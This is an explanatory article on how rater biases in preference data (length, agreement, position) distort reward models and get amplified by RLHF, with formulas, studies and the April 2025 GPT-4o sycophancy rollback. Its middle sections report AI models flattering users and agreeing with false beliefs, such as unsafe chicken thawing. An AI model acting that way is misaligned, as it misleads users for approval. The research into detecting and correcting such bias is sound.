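$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\kappa}\times\text{average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour}.$$

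The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measures how far a policy has moved from the reference. Suppose two answers differ only in length, which has no real value, but raters add 0.5 to the reward of the longer one. A learner that assumes the raters are fair infers a reward gap of 0.5 when the true gap is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The biased raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, while fair raters would choose it 50% of the time, and the divergence between these probabilities is 0.030. If the gap must lie between 0 and 0.5, $\kappa$ is about 0.2 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.31. A modest bias in the votes therefore causes a modest error in the reward, though training may enlarge its effect on the policy.

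Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over a game. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and had the learner infer the pad's location from the recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people played, the inferred location became more accurate.

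The researchers could see this improvement because they knew where the pad was. Developers don't know the true value of length. A model that assumes fair raters fits the votes as well as one that assumes biased raters, so fit can't show which is closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model of how people behave would be enough to identify the true reward. They leave to future work the case where the model is wrong and even a correct one wouldn't be enough.

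*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a reason not to assume by default that raters are unbiased. In its simulations, wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from random noise harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A learner that knew what kind of mistake people made could sometimes infer their preferences better than if they had made no mistakes.

### Provoking a bias

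If watching people isn't enough, an observer can try changing what happens to them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown probability of success. The observer sees only the choices. A biased user misperceives some outcomes but otherwise learns from them as an unbiased user would.

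Suppose a user with a fixed bias perceives every success correctly but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed 70% of the time, and the user chooses exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 70% of the time. Because the two users' choices have the same distribution, an observer can't tell them apart, however long the observer watches. Classifiers trained on these choices performed no better than chance, which is consistent with the proof.

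An observer can detect confirmation bias because it depends on what the user already believes. The more a biased user trusts an option, the more of its failures they dismiss. If the observer makes a trusted option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user switches to another, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 rounds of forced choices and failures almost completely separated the two types of user. A version that let users choose freely, and intervened only when they picked the option being tested, took 27 rounds.

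The method does not work for every bias. If the fixed bias only makes the user miss some successes, forced failures cannot distinguish the two types of user, because both see a failure as a failure. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose other fixed biases, and a constant preference for length resembles a fixed bias more than a belief that resists evidence. They tested no human users, consider 16 consecutive failures too disruptive for real interactions, and say that observers should never fabricate outcomes. Their test also requires the observer to know that the option failed, and a developer comparing two chatbot answers usually has no equivalent fact about their quality.

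### What can settle the constant

Suppose an editing experiment shows that length adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Dividing that 0.5 between quality and bias requires further information or a decision.

Trusted labels are the most direct source of evidence about a bias. If some raters are known to have no bias toward length, their votes on the edited pairs show how much length is worth. If they choose the longer version 55% of the time, length is worth 0.2, and the other 0.3 is shared bias. This takes a large trusted sample, because with only 100 votes the standard error would be at least as large as the estimate. The raters' lack of bias also has to be established, and their agreement with the other raters isn't evidence of it.

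A developer can check some outcomes without trusting anyone's taste, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or whether people who read the advice about thawed chicken then handle it safely. If longer answers don't improve these outcomes, that counts against rewarding length. But these checks don't cover everything that matters in an answer. A test of correctness, for example, doesn't show how much a clear explanation is worth or how to weigh it against the reader's time.

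Researchers can estimate the shared bias with an intervention that changes the bias but not the value of the responses. For example, telling raters to ignore padding might lower the effect of length from 0.5 to 0.2. The difference of 0.3 estimates the shared bias if the instruction removed all of the bias and none of the raters' legitimate preference for detail. If it removed only part of the bias and none of that preference, 0.3 is a lower bound.

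The last option is to state a target for the policy instead of estimating the bias. If the reference policy writes the long version with probability $q$ and the developer wants probability $t$, Ferrara and colleagues show that the reward for length should be

$$c=\beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

With $\beta=0.1$, raising the probability from 30% to 50% requires a reward of 0.085. The fit to the votes doesn't change, because the shared bias absorbs the difference. A target makes most sense for attributes with an obvious fair rate, such as whether the policy signs a letter with a man's or a woman's name. Length has no such rate, so Ferrara and colleagues keep the reference policy's tendency by default, including any bias it already has.

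## How training enlarges a small bias

A bias that barely shows in the votes can have a large effect on what the trained model writes. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers open by praising the user's question before training. The praise doesn't make an answer better, but it adds 0.2 to the log-odds that raters pick that answer. Between two otherwise equal answers, they pick the one with praise 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 comparisons to tell that rate from chance. After training with a penalty strength of 0.1, 88% of the chatbot's answers open with praise.

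### Where the enlargement comes from

The ideal policy weights each response by its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the rest, and suppose that the reward model has learned $r(x,y)+b\,\delta(y)$, where $r$ is the true quality and $b$ is the error. Then

$$\pi_b(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\cdot e^{b\,\delta(y)/\beta}.$$

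Without the last factor, this is the policy that unbiased votes would produce. The last factor multiplies the weight of every response with the attribute by $e^{b/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone. Dividing all the weights by their sum doesn't change their ratios, so

$$\text{odds of the attribute with the bias} = e^{b/\beta}\times\text{odds without it}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises a starting rate of 50% to 88%. The table shows the effect of the same bias at other penalty strengths and starting rates.

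| Rate without the bias | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 36% |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same factor for raters under strain. In their example, a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With $\beta=0.1$, that would move the policy from 50% to 77%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a much weaker penalty, $\beta=0.001$, as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The effect depends only on the ratio $b/\beta$, so penalty strengths from two projects are comparable only if their rewards have the same scale.

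Training enlarges real differences in quality by the same rule. If praise wasted enough of the reader's time to lower quality by 0.3, the net reward for it would be $-0.1$, and training with $\beta=0.1$ would cut the rate of praise from 50% to 27%. A small bias therefore has the most influence when the candidate responses are about equally good.

That is often the case with jokes and stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor typical text, meaning text to which a language model already gives a high probability. They write the reward as true quality plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which makes the ideal policy proportional to

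$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer, so the model keeps telling the same joke. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores in HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The estimates are 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. They can't be used directly in the exponent, because they come from the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Typical text may also be easier to read, in which case part of the preference for it is not a bias.

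### Agreement with a user's false belief

Suppose a user writes that chicken left to thaw on the counter overnight can safely go back in the freezer. One response agrees and another corrects the mistake. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree in such cases sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training increases it. In that paper $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength, but the formulas below keep $\beta$ as the penalty strength itself.

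Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The ideal policy agrees with probability $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $r$ is now the learned reward, the average is over the reference policy's responses, and $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the reference policy's own rate of agreement, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, gives the change due to training:

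$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $p$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. This is more general than the calculation for praise, because the reward for agreeing can vary between responses.

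When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\times\big(\text{mean reward for agreeing}-\text{mean reward for correcting}\big).$$

So light training increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap.

The reward gap comes from votes on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. The bias statistic is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits their preferences perfectly, each pair's log-odds equal the difference between its two rewards, so the bias statistic equals the mean reward gap.

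The bias statistic averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most votes. Suppose all corrections are equally good, 90% of agreeing responses beat them 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but the bias statistic is about $-0.1$ because the few very bad responses have strongly negative log-odds.

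If raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a positive statistic guarantees a positive gap only when it is large enough. Shapira and colleagues prove that the statistic must exceed $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the preference probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is about 0.22, so a statistic of 0.2 would not guarantee a positive gap.

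Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy, by generating $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-$N$ selection, and it changes the rate of agreement by

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\;U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. With $N=10$, selection makes a response at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely and cuts a median response to about a fiftieth of its former probability. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing responses crowd the top of the ranking. Here only the order of the rewards counts, so a small bias can matter a great deal when the rewards are close together.

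### How far votes and reward models favor agreement

A tilt of 0.2 is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, then used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. A single feature changed the probability of winning by up to about 6 percentage points, which is 0.24 in log-odds for an otherwise even pair. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

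Agreement is often right, however, and preferring it in those cases isn't a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

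Gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The result weakens the idea that people generally vote for flattery, but the data may still be unsafe to train on, since a reward model could learn from the many valid claims to reward agreement and then do the same for invalid ones.

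Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in reward models. They used factual questions, mainly from the public datasets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, as adapted by Sharma and colleagues. In some versions the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

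The corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing responses had it on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Some of the measured bias toward agreement may come from style, because the two sets of instructions could have produced responses that differed in length or confidence, and the researchers didn't control for these differences.

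They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They applied best-of-$N$ selection to responses from a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As $N$ grew, the rate of agreement rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on prompts where it had favored correction. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winners, but it shows that the tilt carries over to responses from another model. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the version before preference training. The share of prompts tilting each way doesn't explain that rise by itself, because most tilted toward correction. The size of the tilt on each prompt and how evenly the model's initial responses were split between agreement and correction also matter.

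Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer answers that confirm it.

### A penalty on agreement

The same formulas show how much reward to take away. Shapira and colleagues ask for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy from ordinary training. There is exactly one, and training reaches it by subtracting the following from the reward of every agreeing response:

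$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

If agreeing and correcting responses differ only by a constant bias of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. If training would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

Like the targets of Ferrara and colleagues, the penalty fixes an outcome rather than estimating how biased raters are. That outcome is the reference policy's own rate of agreement, so any sycophancy already in that policy stays. The penalty also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect agreement reliably, which is hard when a response endorses a belief only by its framing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest using one value for all prompts. They didn't test the penalty,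 but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

### When a bias does not grow

Training enlarges a bias very little if the reference policy almost never produces the attribute, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Multiplying odds of one in a million by 7.4 still leaves them negligible. The same term is small when the model already agrees nearly always. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, training has little sycophancy to amplify. How rare the attribute must be to stay rare depends on the penalty. A 1% rate stays below 7% with $\beta=0.1$ but reaches 36% with $\beta=0.05$.

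Agreement also falls if the reward gap favors correction. Raters may add 0.2 for agreement and still prefer the accurate answer about the chicken by a wide margin, which training then enlarges.

The average gap can mislead when the penalty is weak, because a few responses with very high rewards dominate $m_1$ or $m_0$. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average. From a starting rate of 50%, training with $\beta=2$ raises agreement to 55%, but training with $\beta=0.5$ lowers it to 15%, because the policy concentrates on the few excellent corrections. In the earlier example, the bias statistic is $-0.1$, but training with $\beta=0.1$ would raise agreement from 50% to 98%, because the policy would stop producing the few terrible agreeing responses. The statistic is therefore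 a guide to the effect of light training, while predicting the effect of a small $\beta$ requires the full distribution of rewards.

### From the ideal policy to real training

All these results describe a policy that solves the training objective exactly, and most also assume unlimited votes. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small $\beta$, such a network tends to settle on a few high-reward outputs instead of the spread of responses given by the formula. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate on a few outputs to the reward term itself, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. Both effects could make an attribute more dominant than the formula predicts.

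Real training can also change a policy much less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against AI judges instructed to stress values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had searched for values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only 2.95 percentage points higher than with judges instructed to play down the same values. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others decreased it. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model also favored many other things.

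Not all of a model's agreement with users comes from preference training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models adopt the source's answer more often than the user's. Some factual sycophancy may therefore be part of a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

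On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That fits a reward gap that changes sign when a developer adds a signal that favors agreement.

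OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. User trials like this measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users share a bias toward agreement, it raises these measures as well as the reward, so these trials are poorly suited to detecting it.

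OpenAI trained a model on user feedback, had favorable user data when it decided to release the model, and then withdrew it for being too sycophantic. How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. It also didn't publish the reward gaps, the penalty strength, or the rates of agreement before and after the update, all of which are needed to check whether the model changed as much as the formula predicts.

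## Position effects

Position effects come from where or when a response appears within the pair. Some raters favor the response on the left, and others favor the one they read last. Moving first in chess and playing at home in baseball give similar advantages. So does ranking high in search results, which attracts clicks regardless of what the result contains.

### A constant for the first slot

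In 1977, the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover such advantages. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives their formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + p\,z,$$

where $z$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. A positive $p$ favors the first slot and a negative $p$ the second. Standard software estimates $p$ along with the quality scores. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) fits the model to the games of seven baseball teams and finds a home advantage of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.13. That multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35, so it wins 57.5% of games against an equally good team.

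Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in log-odds, and raters add 0.3 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. A then wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. A developer who always put A first would estimate a quality gap of 0.8, and one who always put it second would estimate 0.2. The average of the two win rates is 62.0%, close to the 62.2% expected without a position effect. Counterbalancing, which means showing every pair equally often in both orders, therefore nearly cancels the effect without estimating it. Randomizing the order of each comparison has the same result on average.

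The small discrepancy arises because counterbalancing averages probabilities, while the model adds log-odds. The average is always closer to 50% than the true preference, but it never crosses 50%, because $\sigma(g+p)+\sigma(g-p)$ is greater than 1 exactly when the quality gap $g$ is positive. With $p=0.3$, the effect is about the same as flipping 1% of the labels at random. With $p=2$ and a true gap of 0.5, A would win 92% of the time in first place and 18% in second. The average would be 55.3%, which gives an estimated gap of only 0.21. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of AI judges, notes the extreme case, in which a judge that always picks the first text scores 50% on every pair. Counterbalancing keeps the bias from favoring either text, but it can't recover the information lost when raters ignore the content.

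Adding a constant on the log-odds scale changes the win rate most for close pairs. Adding 0.3 raises the win rate from 50% to 57% when the responses are equally good, but only from 95% to 96% when the first is better by 3 on this scale. The constant may also vary between pairs. Glickman suspects that strong chess players make better use of the first move than weak ones, although he found only weak evidence of this in 11,802 decisive games. With chatbot responses, $p$ could vary with the length of the answers, since a rater may tire before finishing the second. Counterbalancing still works when $p$ varies, because each pair's own effect cancels when the order changes, but a model with a single $p$ would be slightly wrong for every pair.

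### Raters who click one side

Position effects can also differ between raters. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for raters on crowdsourcing platforms who favor one side. Some of these raters never read the items and always click the same button to collect their pay. Others favor a side only when they are tired or the choice is hard.

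The model assigns a number $Y$ to each vote, which is 1 if rater $k$ picks the left item $i$ and −1 if the rater picks the right item $j$:

$$Y = s_i - s_j + \gamma_k + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the rater's own position effect. Xu and colleagues assume that it is zero for most raters, and they look for the exceptions by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum\big(Y-(s_i-s_j)-\gamma_k\big)^2+\lambda\sum_k|\gamma_k|.$$

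The second term is a penalty that keeps most $\gamma_k$ at exactly zero. As the researcher lowers $\lambda$, more raters get a nonzero $\gamma_k$, usually starting with those who favor one side most clearly. If $\lambda$ is too low, the method also flags honest raters.

Xu and colleagues adapt the knockoff filter to decide where to stop. For each rater, they construct an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the rest of the data as the rater's real variable, but no connection of its own to the votes. If a rater has no position effect, the real and artificial variables are equally likely to enter the model first. The number of artificial variables that enter before their real counterparts therefore estimates how many raters the method has flagged by mistake. The researcher sets a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged raters who have no position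 effect, and the filter flags as many raters as the limit allows. The proof that the filter keeps to this limit requires at least as many comparisons as items plus twice the number of raters.

After the filter identifies the biased raters, a final step refits the scores with a separate $\gamma_k$ for each of these raters. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* describes the method as discarding their votes, but the formula for the final step includes those votes.

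Xu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated votes from 150 raters, 50 of whom had a position effect. With the limit set at 10%, between 9.7% and 12.6% of the flagged raters were honest, depending on how often the raters made mistakes. The filter found at least 48 of the 50 biased raters on average.

They then applied the filter to real votes. In one dataset, 94 volunteers judged which of two people in photographs was older, and the filter flagged 17 of them. One had clicked left 63 times out of 63, and another had clicked left 213 times and right 66 times. Correcting for the flagged raters changed the order of some photographs of people close in age, and the new order agreed better with their true ages. In a test of image quality, all 20 raters flagged for one reference image had favored the left side. The researchers traced this to the platform, which had selected the left button by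 default, so raters could submit answers without choosing anything.

A cutoff on the share of left clicks alone would be less reliable than a filter that also considers agreement with the overall ranking. In a dataset about reading difficulty, two raters each clicked left on all six of their pairs. The filter flagged only the rater who agreed with the ranking on three pairs, not the one who agreed on five. If the better item is equally likely to be on either side, an honest rater picks left six times in a row about once in 64 tries, so a workforce of hundreds could easily include a few such raters. But six votes provide little evidence either way, and relying on agreement with the ranking could penalise an honest rater with unusual taste.

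The method also assumes that most raters have no position effect, which rules out a slight effect shared by all raters. Adding a common constant, as Davidson and Beaver do, would allow for a shared effect, and the filter could then detect raters who depart from it.

### Answers that ignore quality

The model factorBT, from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, describes inattention differently. Each answer comes either from the quality of the items or from features of the task that should be irrelevant. The probability that rater $k$ picks item $i$ over item $j$ is

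$$w_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-w_k)\,\sigma(r_k\cdot x_{ij}).$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of the rater's answers that depend on quality. The vector $x_{ij}$ lists the irrelevant features, such as position, which is 1 if item $i$ is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The vector $r_k$ describes how strongly the rater reacts to each feature.

Suppose a rater judges quality in 80% of comparisons and clicks left in 90% of the rest. A response that is better by 0.5 then wins 67.8% of the time on the left and 51.8% on the right. A response that is better by 4 wins 96.6% of the time on the left and 80.6% on the right. The difference is 16 percentage points in both cases because the rater sometimes clicks left without reading the responses, regardless of how much better one is. In the Davidson-Beaver model with $p=0.3$, the response that is better by 4 would win 98.7% of the time on the left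 and 97.6% on the right. That model therefore suits raters who are swayed by position when the decision is close, while factorBT suits raters who sometimes don't read the responses.

Counterbalancing works for both kinds of rater. In factorBT, swapping the sides changes the sign of the position feature, and $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. If position is the only irrelevant feature, the average over the two orders is

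$$w_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+\frac{1-w_k}{2}.$$

This is the formula for random flips at a rate of $(1-w_k)/2$, or 10% for the rater in the example, so changing the layout has turned a systematic bias into random noise.

The experimental support for factorBT is mixed. In a simulation that followed the model's assumptions, the estimated quality scores correlated at 0.92 with the true scores, and the estimated reactions to irrelevant features correlated at about 0.5 with the true reactions. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51 for this simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.92 correlation because guessing would score about 0.5.

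The next experiment used 13,856 real comparisons of how hard texts are to read, and added simulated raters who always chose the first text. FactorBT ranked the texts more accurately than the other methods even without simulated raters, and only its accuracy held steady as their number rose to match that of the real raters. But the test favors factorBT, because the simulated raters behaved just as factorBT assumes inattentive raters do.

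A third test compared the first page of Google's search results with the fifth page of Yandex's, using raters from Yandex's platform. Google's page should have won easily. As the researchers added raters who always clicked left, only factorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked Google ahead throughout. When they added both raters who always clicked left and raters who always chose Yandex to another dataset, CrowdBT, which estimates each rater's reliability but does not model position effects, looked more stable than factorBT.

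### How large the effect is in people

When people compare chatbot answers, position seems to have a small effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments from three to five raters on most pairs of responses and combined them into one verdict per pair. Response 2 won 41.6% of the time, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of the 5.1-point difference came from pairs where the winner was only "slightly better". If position caused the whole difference, being second would add about 0.13 to a response's log-odds of winning.

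This difference may have arisen because raters favored the answer they read last, or because stronger models supplied Response 2 more often. The raters also scored each response's helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. But the raters could see both responses when they scored them, so position could have affected these scores too. Comparing how often each model supplied Response 2 would help to separate the two causes, and randomizing the order would have avoided the problem.

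*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) controlled the order of the responses. Raters compared answers from 30 language models in ten Indian languages, and each model appeared as Response A as often as Response B. Neither position had a clear advantage. The study also repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same.

That figure is surprisingly high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their verdicts even when the answers were not deliberately swapped. Watts and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters on each pair, which hides some individual inconsistency. Their models also ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that performed poorly in these languages, so many pairs were probably easy to judge. Position rarely changed the verdict on these pairs, but it could matter more when both answers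 are good.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that compared four responses instead of two. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four models at once, shown in four panels in random order, and then rank them. Without a position effect, the model in each panel would be ranked first 25% of the time. The shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, and only the last panel had a significant advantage.

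Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. In one version GPT-4o ranked the conversations that people had held, and in the other it ranked conversations it had held itself. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of ranking a model best in the last panel with the odds in the first, so a value of 1 would mean the two odds are equal.

| Who did the ranking | First panel ranked best | Last panel ranked best | Odds ratio |
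|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o, ranking people's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, ranking its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% | 0.16 |

An odds ratio of 1.19 is 0.17 in log-odds. If the effect were the same with two responses, the one in the favored position would win about 54% of the time against an equally good alternative. That is close to the figure from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and people in both studies favored the last position. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who read left to right pay more attention to the right of the screen, but didn't test this.

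Other figures are harder to interpret. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, people who had a preference chose Response A 58% to 64% of the time on four of the five criteria. If responses were assigned to sides at random, this would be a large effect in favor of the first slot, but the votes would look the same if better models tended to supply Response A.

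*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that people picked the same slot in both orders 20% of the time. This rate alone doesn't show a position bias, because a rater who tosses a coin each time picks the first slot twice in 25% of cases and the second slot twice in another 25%. Random noise raises the first-slot and second-slot rates equally, so a position effect appears as a difference between them.

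Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve AI judges and found that they favored the first slot, picking it in both orders 15.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the second slot. Only 64.8% of their verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. The judges varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, picked the first slot in both orders 45.7% of the time and the second 3.5%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2.2% and 1.1%. Developers who use AI judges to label training data can counterbalance too, by asking the judge about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes.

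### What carries over to fine-tuning

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately and never receives its position as an input, so it can't learn to prefer the left side as such. Neither can DPO. If the order is randomised for every vote, a position effect only adds slight noise to the training data for both methods. An effect of 0.17 does about as much damage as flipping less than half a percent of the labels. Randomisation is then enough, and modelling the position effect would add little.

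Randomisation fails if position correlates with something in the reward model's input, as when a developer always shows a new chatbot's answers second and an old one's first. If raters add 0.17 to the score of the second answer and the two chatbots are equally good, the new one wins 54% of the time. The reward model then learns to reward whatever distinguishes the new chatbot's answers. If they always end with a summary and the old one's never do, the reward model could assign the entire 0.17 to the summary. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of a summary by 5.5, raising a rate of 50% to 85%.

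*PerSo* (2026) describes a test in which people and language models choose between two persuaders. The models saw the persuaders in random order, but the correct answer came second in most of the items people saw. People's choices of the second option therefore reflect both accuracy and any position effect, and the paper advises interpreting them with caution.

If the order wasn't random but varied somewhat, a developer could add the Davidson-Beaver term to the loss:

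$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+p\,z\big),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. For DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces $r$. Training would estimate $p$ along with everything else, and the developer would drop it afterwards, since a chatbot's user sees only one answer. This costs one extra parameter, or one per rater, but the data must include the original slot of each response. A dataset that lists only "chosen" and "rejected" responses has lost that information. Later processing can also erase it. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, merged three sets of human preferences and assigned the responses to sides A and B at random. That was suitable for testing AI judges, but people's votes then split evenly between A and B whatever position effect they had.

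Reward models that read both responses together can develop position effects of their own, even when the people who supplied the labels have none. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) recommends randomising the order of the responses during training to prevent this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model's score on an instruction-following test varied between 75.8 and 29.6 depending on the order of the responses. The paper's own model, which saw the responses in random order during reinforcement learning, was much more stable.

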